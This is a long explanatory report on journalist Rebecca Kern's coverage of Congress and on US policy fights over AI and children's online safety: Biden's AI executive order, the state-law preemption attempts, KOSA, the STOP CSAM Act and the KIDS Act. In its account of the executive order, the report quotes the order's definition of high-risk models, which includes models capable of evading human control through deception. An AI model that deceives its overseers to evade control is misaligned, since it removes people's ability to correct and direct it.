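# Rebecca Kern's reporting on Congress, AI and online safety

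## Who is Rebecca Kern, and what was her beat at Politico?

Rebecca Kern is an American journalist who reports from Washington on Congress and the regulation of technology companies. In November 2021 she joined Politico, a politics and policy news organisation, where she covered online speech, children's safety, privacy and, at times, artificial intelligence. She later worked in public affairs for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. She has since returned to journalism and is now a senior correspondent at The Capitol Forum, a subscription news service on antitrust and regulation.

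### From Bloomberg to The Capitol Forum

Kern studied journalism at American University in Washington and covered several other subjects before technology. Ahmed (2021), in *Politico taps Kern for tech team*, lists freelance pieces on apartment rentals and higher education for The Washington Post Express, work for medical and pharmaceutical trade publications, and jobs at Bloomberg covering consumer product safety and energy. According to the National Press Foundation, a non-profit that trains journalists, she covered the Department of Energy under President Obama's secretary, Ernest Moniz, and President Trump's, Rick Perry, who took over in 2017. She also went to Puerto Rico to report on the electric grid's recovery after Hurricane Maria, which struck the same year.

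She began covering technology at Bloomberg Government, the company's news service on federal policy, where she reported on privacy, telecommunications and cybersecurity and helped start a newsletter, the Tech and Cyber Briefing. She probably made the switch around 2020, since Roush (2025), in *Capitol Forum hires Kern to cover antitrust*, counted five years of technology coverage up to November 2025. Fortune republished some of her Bloomberg stories from this period, and its author page for her, *Rebecca Kern*, lists three. She co-wrote two of them, one on Apple's handling of its Chinese customers' data and one on President Biden's appeal to chief executives over cybersecurity. She wrote the third alone, published on 26 October 2021, which previewed that day's Senate testimony by YouTube, TikTok and Snap.

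Less than a month later she was at Politico. Ahmed described her new beat as online speech, misinformation, content moderation (the decisions platforms make about which posts to remove or restrict) and broader technology policy on Capitol Hill. That description doesn't mention children's safety or AI, but senators didn't introduce the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the bill at the centre of the children's safety debate, until February 2022, and ChatGPT didn't appear until that November. Her beat grew as Congress took up new subjects. The Capitol Forum's *Rebecca Kern*, her current staff biography, lists children's online safety and privacy among her subjects at Politico and Bloomberg Government. Another Capitol Forum version of the biography also credits her with obtaining the text of the Biden administration's AI executive order.

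Kern's departure from Politico has no published date, but she was still contributing to its technology newsletter on 7 February 2024. She had most likely changed jobs by 2 August 2024, when the government sued TikTok over children's privacy (Gerut 2024, *TikTok parent sued for ‘massive-scale invasions of children’s privacy’*), because The Capitol Forum says that she oversaw the FTC's communications on that case. She could have taken over those communications after the filing, but not much later, because her biography places her at the agency under its chair Lina Khan. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had picked Khan's successor by 10 December 2024 (Rugaber 2024), and Khan's time as chair ended the following month.

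One example of the work is the TikTok suit, which the Justice Department brought on the FTC's behalf under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The law requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC alleged that TikTok had knowingly let millions of younger children use accounts meant for users 13 and over, and that its reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. It also accused the company of violating a 2019 order issued over earlier COPPA violations.

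Tech Policy Press' *Rebecca Kern*, an undated contributor page at an online publication on technology and democracy, calls the job a "short stint" and describes her as a freelance writer on technology policy. Roush reported her hiring by The Capitol Forum on 18 November 2025 and said she would cover antitrust. FOSI's *Rebecca Kern*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, instead says she joined as The Capitol Forum's first technology policy reporter on Capitol Hill. The two accounts could equally describe one job or two stages, with technology first and antitrust later, because the FOSI biography is undated and the hiring notice already names antitrust. Her current biography says she covers antitrust and competition issues on Capitol Hill.

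Kern's known Politico work, on technology regulation, came before she spoke for a technology regulator. She now covers antitrust and competition policy, which the same agency helps to enforce. That order matters to readers who consider the government job when judging her reporting.

### Politico Pro and Morning Tech

Much of what Politico's technology reporters write goes first to paying subscribers. Politico Pro, which the company founded in 2011, sells detailed policy news to people who follow legislation for a living, including lobbyists, company lawyers, congressional staff, officials and advocacy groups. The newsletters link to Politico's bill tracker, a directory of members of Congress and a calendar of events, and the subscriber copies list account managers alongside the author. Reporters also brief customers directly. Politico's *AI and Tech State of Play* (2026) advertised a June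 2026 briefing whose speakers included Gabby Miller, by then Politico's Capitol Hill technology reporter.

Morning Tech is this service's daily technology newsletter. One lead author writes or assembles each issue with help from colleagues. The February 2024 issues went out before 6 a.m. Eastern time. Each issue starts with the main story, followed by shorter items under headings such as "On the Hill" for Congress and "On K Street" for lobbying, then job changes and the day's hearings and panels. The label "First in MT" marks items for which Politico had a letter or document before other outlets did.

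Its readers are often the people it writes about. *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (Culhane, 2024), the issue of 6 February 2024, reported on Senator John Hickenlooper's ideas for AI policy, and his Senate website hosts a copy. Advertisers want to reach the same readers. A project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, sponsored the issue of 20 November 2025, *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025), and used the space to urge Congress to reject a bill on app stores.

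This readership shapes the reporting. An item may cover a senator's letter or a failed request on the Senate floor, which is too minor for a general newspaper but useful to someone whose client could gain or lose money from the bill. The items also require a good deal of background knowledge. Readers outside Washington can often follow the procedural news but aren't told what is at stake.

### How much of a story is hers

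Politico gives Kern three different levels of credit in its work, and newsletters and joint projects make it hard to tell who reported what.

The strongest form of credit is a by-line, which names the reporters who wrote a story. When Kern is the only reporter named, the story is her work, apart from the usual editing. When she shares the by-line, as she did with Justin Sink on the 2021 cybersecurity story, both reporters are responsible for the whole story, and the by-line does not show which of them got a particular quotation or document.

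A "with help from" credit is weaker evidence of authorship. Culhane (2024) gives one to Brendan Bordelon and Kern in *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November*, the Morning Tech of 7 February 2024. The issue covers state bills on election deepfakes, Amazon's lobbying on AI, subsidies for chip makers, a letter to the Labor Department and a children's safety bill that stalled in the Senate. Kern may well have written the last item, which fits her beat closely, but the items are unsigned, so it would be wrong to credit her with any of them. Sometimes the text names the reporters, as in Miller's issue of November 2025, which states that Bordelon and Christine Mui obtained the draft of a White House order on state AI laws.

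Being listed as a member of a team is the weakest kind of credit. The Morning Tech of 6 February 2024 ends with the addresses of twelve editors and reporters, including Kern, but the line of thanks at the top names three other people. Her place on the list shows that she worked on the technology desk that week, but it isn't evidence that she wrote any of the issue. Similarly, when a large group of reporters works on one big story, a list of the group's members doesn't show what each person did.

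### The legal terms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook. Many bills would add exceptions to this protection. One that Miller described in November 2025 would make companies liable when their recommendation algorithms promote harmful posts that lead to foreseeable injury or death.

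A duty of care instead places a legal obligation on the platform itself. Washington Examiner's *Children online safety bills breeze through Senate in rare bipartisan win* (2024) explained that KOSA's version would require platforms, including social media and gaming sites, to take reasonable steps against potential harms. The bill that passed the Senate would also require platforms to turn on their most protective settings for children by default and let minors turn off addictive features, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Overwhelmingly Passes Children’s Online Privacy Legislation*.

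Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Companies that operate nationally tend to want it because following one rule costs less than following fifty. Opponents fear that a weak federal law will override stronger state laws. This dispute comes up in almost every technology bill. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reported that it helped split the parties in March 2026 over the KIDS Act, a House package of children's online safety bills.

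The same package shows how a bill moves through Congress. A bill goes first to a committee, which can amend it at a meeting called a markup and then votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed. Committee approval makes a bill ready for a floor vote but does not guarantee one, because the chamber's leaders set the schedule. The House did not vote on the KIDS Act until 29 June, when it passed the bill by 267 to 117, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Leaders Celebrate House Passage of KIDS Act* (2026). The other chamber must then pass the same text before the bill can go to the president.

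The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks it. On 6 February 2024 Senator Josh Hawley tried this route for the STOP CSAM Act, which would let people who suffered sexual exploitation online as children sue the platforms that hosted the material. The Judiciary Committee had approved the bill unanimously the previous spring. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, objected that the bill would weaken encryption, which ended the attempt, Culhane reported. Without unanimous consent, supporters need floor time and usually a cloture vote, which limits debate and requires 60 of the 100 senators. *Child Online Safety Law Clears the US Senate* (Miller, 2024) reports that KOSA and a companion privacy bill took that route in July 2024 and passed by 91 to 3.

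### What she has said in her own voice

Kern is a news reporter whose stories set out what lawmakers and companies want, and her choice of subjects is poor evidence of her own views on them. She has also spoken outside her stories. On 30 November 2022, she was one of six speakers who briefed journalists on data privacy law at the National Press Foundation. The others included a technology lobbyist, a Meta privacy manager and the managing director of a professional association for privacy specialists.

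In National Press Foundation's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) Didn't Pass* (2022), Kern explained why the bill, which would have given the country its first comprehensive privacy law, had stalled. It had passed its House committee with what she called "a very impressively large bipartisan vote". Republicans wanted preemption, which would replace state laws with one federal standard. Democrats wanted a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over privacy violations without waiting for a government agency, and Kern said they had not been willing to give that up. Republicans had accepted such a right with a two-year delay, but the bill still lacked the support of Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee.

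Most of this is Kern explaining other people's positions, but two remarks come a little closer to a judgement. She pointed out that the United States was one of the few developed countries without a federal privacy law, and she said that "the FTC has been continually underfunded". The FTC would share enforcement of the bill with state attorneys general, and she made the remark while discussing whether the bill could be enforced. That was more than a year before her last known work for Politico, and it is thin evidence for any wider view of the agency, which she later joined.

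Her description of the deadlock held up well. In spring 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, proposed a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. By the end of June, *June 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2024) was reporting "a surprising setback to federal privacy legislation".

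## What did she report on federal AI policy, and what happened next?

Kern's biography at The Capitol Forum mentions one AI story, for which she obtained the "exclusive text" of President Biden's executive order on AI. Politico reported on a draft of the order on Friday 27 October 2023, and Biden signed it the following Monday as Executive Order 14110. A Politico editor said that more than a dozen reporters analysed the document. Axios also obtained a draft and quoted from it the same day as Politico, in *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023), so the text may not have been strictly exclusive. Politico may have been first by some hours, or may have had a fuller text.

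### The draft and the signed order

Politico reported that the order would involve much of the government. Biden would have numerous agencies monitor the risks of AI and develop new uses for it while trying to protect workers, according to Reuters' *Biden to deploy federal agencies to monitor the risks of AI*, which cited Politico. Makers of the most powerful models would have to report to the government. This Week Health's *Sweeping new Biden order aims to alter the AI landscape*, a short digest of the story for readers in health technology, also lists easier immigration for AI experts, a new AI council, and work on copyright, schools and discrimination in housing and lending.

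Most of those subjects reappear in the eight guiding principles of the signed order, which the government published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Axios quoted a line from its draft that promised "careful oversight, engagement with affected communities, and rigorous regulation". The signed order's principle on civil rights has the same line, with a list of earlier policies where Axios had put an ellipsis. This suggests that the leaked text was close to final, though a single sentence can't show that nothing changed over the weekend, and Axios and Politico may have had different versions.

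The order's strictest rule applied to a small group of companies. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological or other mass-casualty weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards for ordinary users. The order set a provisional threshold for the reporting rule of 10^26 computing operations used in training.

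Biden compelled the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Leading AI companies had already voluntarily pledged to submit their products to security tests. The order went further and required developers of the most advanced systems to share test results with the government, as Semafor's *Biden to sign sweeping artificial intelligence order* reported on the day of the signing. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) noted in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, also had to share information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

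A year later, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due by then, more than a hundred in all. This is the government's own count, and it measures completed tasks, not whether they made AI safer. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order and issued a replacement titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", as Glover notes in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*. The developers' duty to report rested on the order alone, so it lapsed too.

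Only Congress could have made the rules lasting, and it was still deciding what it wanted. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, where executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates briefed senators. In May 2024, he and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap for AI policy. They urged Congress to gradually raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year and left committees to write the bills. Kern's last known contribution to Politico came three months before the roadmap.

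### Election deepfakes and Amazon's warning

State legislatures were moving faster. In Morning Tech on 7 February 2024, Culhane, with unspecified help from Kern, reported that there were 39 bills in 27 states on the use of AI in campaign messages. Lawmakers had introduced 21 of them in the nearly two weeks since a robocall imitating Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary.

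Some of the bills required campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and the Indiana House had passed one of these unanimously. Others banned certain deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Minnesota had already made it illegal to publish a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person depicted had not consented and the aim was to hurt a candidate or sway the result. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, preferred bans. He compared disclosure to a bank warning its customers that it might defraud them, which would not stop the fraud.

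A bipartisan bill in Congress, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would have banned deepfakes of candidates, but only in federal elections. An organiser at the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that the bill would not protect state and local candidates, though she thought a federal law would give the country more consistent rules. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Federal Communications Commission acted sooner on a narrower problem, announcing the day after the newsletter appeared that robocalls using AI-generated voices were illegal under existing law.

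Amazon wanted Congress to act for a different reason. Its general counsel, David Zapolsky, published a post that morning urging federal lawmakers to "avoid a patchwork of state regulations" and noting that states had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year. Morning Tech compared this with the fight over privacy. After California passed the first state privacy law in 2018, technology companies lobbied for a weaker federal law to override it. They failed and adapted to differing state rules. Morning Tech predicted that lobbying for a federal AI law would grow if states began passing AI laws. Within seventeen months, proposals to preempt state AI laws had reached the floor of both chambers.

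### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious attempt was a provision in the House budget bill of May 2025 to bar states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Using a budget bill helped the provision's supporters because the Senate can pass this type of bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

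The dispute over the text was about definitions. An "automated decision system" included any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics whose output materially influenced a human decision. Some experts thought this could cover "any meaningful use of a computer", according to *May 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). The provision exempted laws with criminal penalties. It was also meant to exempt laws that apply to everyone, such as ordinary consumer protection, but its drafting made that exemption hard to use. Courts might have needed years to decide which laws remained in force.

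Supporters, including House Republicans and industry groups, said that conflicting state laws would hold back American AI companies. They compared the moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. Democrats, civil liberties groups, state lawmakers and attorneys general replied that Congress would remove state protections against discrimination and deepfakes without replacing them. This was the stronger argument, since Congress had no general AI law to replace the state ones.

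The House passed the bill by 215 to 214, but that vote was on the entire budget, so it is weak evidence of support for the moratorium. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter, narrower version, then withdrew her support a day later, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because the compromise had already collapsed and few senators had reason to defend what was left.

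Republicans soon tried again, and by November they were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Congress debated adding it to the annual defence policy bill, which lawmakers try to load with other measures because they consider it certain to pass.

### The White House order against state laws

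The White House had drafted an executive order as an alternative to legislation. It reportedly held the draft back while Congress considered the defence bill, according to *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm noted that the order would not have the force of law and that agencies would have to carry it out. Trump signed it as Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

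Because a president can't repeal state laws, the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any funds from a federal broadband programme that weren't reserved for building networks. Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* traced the funding condition to a version of the failed moratorium. The draft also singled out state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and some laws that require companies to disclose information.

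Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC has also opposed each later step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

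Colorado shows how pressure can change a law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, but the legislature rewrote it before any court decided the cases. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had amended the law before. Industry lobbying failed in Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law the same year even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

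### Children's safety in exchange for preemption

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June it was offering to support the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws. The NO FAKES Act targets unauthorised AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Blackburn was leading the talks for Congress. Her office said the package would not be a "blanket" preemption of all laws on AI or child safety.

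Blackburn was a sensible choice because she had done more than anyone to defeat the 2025 moratorium and had long campaigned for online safety laws. Zweifel-Keegan noted that she was also running for governor of Tennessee and wanted Trump's endorsement. White House officials met conservative advocacy groups and, separately, industry representatives, reportedly including some from Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.

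The trade met resistance over both KOSA and the override of state laws. Children's safety groups wanted KOSA but disliked giving up state laws to get it. White House factions disagreed about how many state laws a deal should override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated*. The House and Senate also disagreed on KOSA itself, because the version in the House's KIDS Act left out the duty of care, which Blackburn considered essential. Senate Majority Leader John Thune warned that many senators worried about infringing on states' rights. Schumer, now the Democratic minority leader, wanted an AI law but saw little time on the calendar to pass one.

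Meanwhile, in a separate House effort, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years and require certain developers to address risks before releasing a model. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

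Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold used in Biden's order. The largest companies would face independent audits and have to report serious safety incidents, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their powers over businesses that use AI, the protection of minors and their own purchasing.

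Its progress stopped there. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

### One national rule or a national minimum

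On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a "floor", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The full text has yet to appear. Kern moderated a panel on preemption at a Washington conference on 1 December, where the three speakers disagreed about what a federal law should leave to the states.

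Matt Schruers, the CCIA's chief executive, argued for one standard across all fifty states. He said some state laws require a service to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal data it could use to do so. States may also define AI products differently. The cost would be hardest on small companies, and some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) quotes him as saying that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective".

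The age verification example is his best evidence because it shows two rules in conflict. The trade group's main estimate is weaker evidence. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If state laws slow adoption less than the CCIA assumes, most of the saving disappears. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

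Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, defended the states, so the split isn't purely partisan. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, which can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. His bill, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce, would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. A federal law like the original FRONTIER Act could block parts of it. He also attacked a proposed three-year preemption clause, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

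Butler took a position between the two. He would accept a national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections, with courts resolving direct conflicts between state and federal law in the usual way. Trahan's floor comes close to this, but it would leave companies with much of the variation they object to, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective". People could disagree, for example, about whether a law that requires more frequent audits but exempts more companies qualifies.

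As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally overrides state AI laws. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill that leaves the stricter state laws in force, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

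## What did she report on children's safety and deepfakes, and where do those bills stand?

In late January 2024 Kern reported in Politico that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was backing the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), under the headline "First tech platform breaks ranks to support kids online safety bill". Of her stories on children's safety, this is the one most securely credited to her, because The Nexus of Privacy's *Business is business*, a campaigner's post against the bill, quotes the opening and names her as the author. Snap was the first company to split publicly from its trade group over KOSA. The group was NetChoice, which represents large technology companies, and a Snap spokesperson gave Politico the news, according to Techdirt's *Snap Breaks Under Pressure, Supports Dangerous KOSA Bill*.

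Snap had a reason to speak up that week because its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was about to appear before the Senate Judiciary Committee with the heads of Meta, TikTok, X and Discord. Spiegel and two of the others agreed to testify only after the committee subpoenaed them, Michigan Public (2024) reported. X endorsed KOSA as the hearing began, and Microsoft also endorsed it.

Critics of the bill thought the companies endorsing it were giving up little. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argued that KOSA would burden Instagram and YouTube far more than Microsoft's own sites, such as LinkedIn and GitHub. His argument is less convincing for Snap, because its main product is popular with teenagers and it would have to comply with the bill itself.

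At the hearing on 31 January 2024, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Richard Blumenthal pressed the executives to say which bills they supported. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing Support for Child Online Safety Legislation at Senate Hearing* rated this among the most useful questioning of the day. A direct answer under oath makes it harder for a company to praise children's safety in general while its trade group lobbies against each bill. Kern's story about Snap mattered to people following the bill for the same reason.

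Politico warned at the time that there was "very little room in an election-year schedule" for floor votes. Semafor's *Lawmakers grill Big Tech CEOs over online child safety* quotes the line without naming a reporter, so it can't be attributed to Kern. The Senate did vote on KOSA that summer, but the bill never became law.

### Hawley, Wyden and the STOP CSAM Act

A week after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley tried and failed to pass the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue platforms. Morning Tech covered the attempt on 7 February 2024, in the issue Culhane wrote with unspecified help from Kern.

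Hawley feared that companies would never change while Section 230 protected them from such suits. He called the law a "sweetheart deal" from Congress to the world's most powerful companies, and he wanted victims to be able to sue them like anyone else.

Senator Ron Wyden feared that the threat of lawsuits over abuse images would lead companies to weaken or drop end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The company carrying them can't check them for abuse images. Wyden called weaker encryption "the single biggest gift" to predators who want to stalk and spy on children, because encryption also keeps strangers out of children's messages and photos.

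Careful drafting could narrow this dispute, because a law can make a company liable for knowingly leaving material online, without treating its use of encryption as evidence of fault. Committee staff were already revising the bill to deal with encryption when Hawley made his request.

Hawley had asked for unanimous consent, so Wyden could block the bill by himself. The bill could still pass, but Hawley now depended on Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, to schedule a vote. Schumer had called children's online safety a priority but had not brought any of the bills to a vote. An aide told Politico that Schumer was waiting for their sponsors to gather more support.

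The STOP CSAM Act expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a new version in May. A more modest bill from the same committee, the REPORT Act, became law in May 2024. It requires platforms to report the enticement and trafficking of children and to keep the evidence for a year.

### KOSA's duty of care

KOSA was the most ambitious of these bills because it covered how platforms work as well as what they host. The Senate's version would require platforms to take reasonable care in creating and using any design feature, such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos or post recommendations, to prevent and reduce specified harms to minors. These harms include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, substance use disorders, bullying and sexual exploitation.

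The free speech objection begins with the difficulty of telling harmful posts from helpful ones. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, gave the example of eating disorders. One video may encourage a disorder, while in another a young person describes having one and explains how others can get help. A platform that handles millions of videos can't reliably tell these apart, and it risks a penalty only if it shows minors too much, so the safest course is to hide the whole subject from them, including videos that might help.

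A second objection concerns adults. In *Kids Online Safety Act (S. 1409)* (2023), a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, the think tank TechFreedom argued that KOSA would in practice force platforms to verify ages, and that both this and the duty of care violated the First Amendment. The bill didn't explicitly require age checks, but a platform that owes special duties to minors has to know which users are minors, and it can't find out without learning something about its adult users too.

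Early versions also let state attorneys general enforce the duty of care. Critics expected officials in conservative states to treat posts about abortion or transgender people as harmful to children. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the bill's lead Republican sponsor, added to that fear in 2023 when she told a conservative group in an interview that she supported KOSA alongside the aim of "protecting minor children from the transgender in this culture". Her office said KOSA was not meant to censor such material.

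Blackburn and Blumenthal, the lead Democrat, revised the bill in February 2024. They narrowed the definition of design features to make clear that the duty covered how a platform influences minors' behaviour, not the views in a post. They also let only the FTC enforce the duty, while states could enforce other parts of the bill. Several LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD, dropped their opposition. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, still opposed the bill because officials could target the feature that delivers a post instead of the post itself.

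The revision dealt better with who would enforce the duty than with the pressure to remove too much content. Even its answer on enforcement depended on who ran the FTC, and GLAAD went back to opposing the bill in 2025, citing changes in the agency's leadership.

The changes worked politically. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, listed 62 cosponsors, two more than the 60 votes needed to end debate. With that support, KOSA no longer needed unanimous consent, so Wyden couldn't stop it on his own.

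### From the Senate's vote to the KIDS Act

The Senate passed KOSA and its companion privacy bill 91–3 on 30 July 2024. Wyden and two Republicans, Rand Paul and Mike Lee, voted no. Kern's last known contribution to Politico had appeared more than five months earlier, and all the later events described here on KOSA and the KIDS Act happened after she had left.

House Republican leaders didn't want the Senate's bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version in September 2024, but late changes to the duty of care led some supporters to withdraw. The full House never voted, and KOSA expired in January 2025. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it that May.

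The Senate later passed the privacy bill, COPPA 2.0, as a separate measure, by unanimous consent in March 2026. The bill would extend the 1998 children's privacy law to teenagers up to 16. Unanimous consent means only that no senator objected, though the Washington Times (2026) took it to mean that all 100 supported the bill. Hawley had not managed to get unanimous consent for the STOP CSAM Act.

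House Republicans pushed the KIDS Act through committee in March, but a June deal between the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, replaced it. The new text combined parts of 14 bills, including versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0. House leaders used a fast-track process that requires support from two-thirds of those voting, according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*. With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes and got 267.

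The House text replaces the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address a list of harms. That list leaves out several of the mental health harms in the Senate's bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The Senate's wording would let the FTC ask whether a company took reasonable care when it built a feature that keeps teenagers scrolling at night, while a company that follows sensible written policies would have a good defence under the House's wording. The House bill does also limit features that lead to compulsive use, according to *The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, a summary from the office of the chair, Representative Brett Guthrie.

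The chambers also disagree about lawsuits. Senator Maria Cantwell said the House's preemption language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*. "The Senate is not interested in having these cases preempted," she told reporters. Pallone replied that the language was written to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, including their own duty of care. Both could be right if the bill spares new state statutes but makes it harder for families to sue under older law on negligence or defective products, though Cantwell's concern matters more for a family already in court.

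Civil liberties groups did not think that dropping the duty of care had improved the House bill. Joe Mullin of the EFF pointed out that, by its own wording, the KOSA part of the package does not require age verification, while other parts set different age rules for different services. He expected companies to respond by checking everyone's age. He also criticized new rules on private and encrypted messages (Masnick, Mullin and Gellis, in *kosa*, Techdirt's collection of posts on the bill).

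On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote, with no recorded opposition. The bill had 75 cosponsors and still included the duty of care. It could go to the Senate floor, but Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, noted that little floor time remained in the year. KOSA had not become law by early December. It and the KIDS Act will both expire with this Congress in January unless the two chambers agree on one text first.

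KOSA rarely lacks support. The Senate has passed a duty of care by a huge margin, and the House has passed a package without one by a two-thirds vote. To get a law quickly, the sponsors would have to give up the duty of care, which they consider the main point of the bill.

### Chatbots and Section 230

Senators wrote KOSA in 2022 with social media in mind. In August 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said it would cover services such as social networks, online games, messaging and video streaming, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. His list did not include chatbots. The version that passed the Senate in 2024 defined an online platform mainly as a forum for content that users post. A chatbot inside a social network could count as one of the network's features, but a separate chatbot app, where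 the user talks only to the machine, probably falls outside the definition.

The KIDS Act includes measures on chatbots. *The KIDS Act*, a summary for constituents from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, lists chatbots with social media and gaming platforms as technologies that can pose substantial risks to children.

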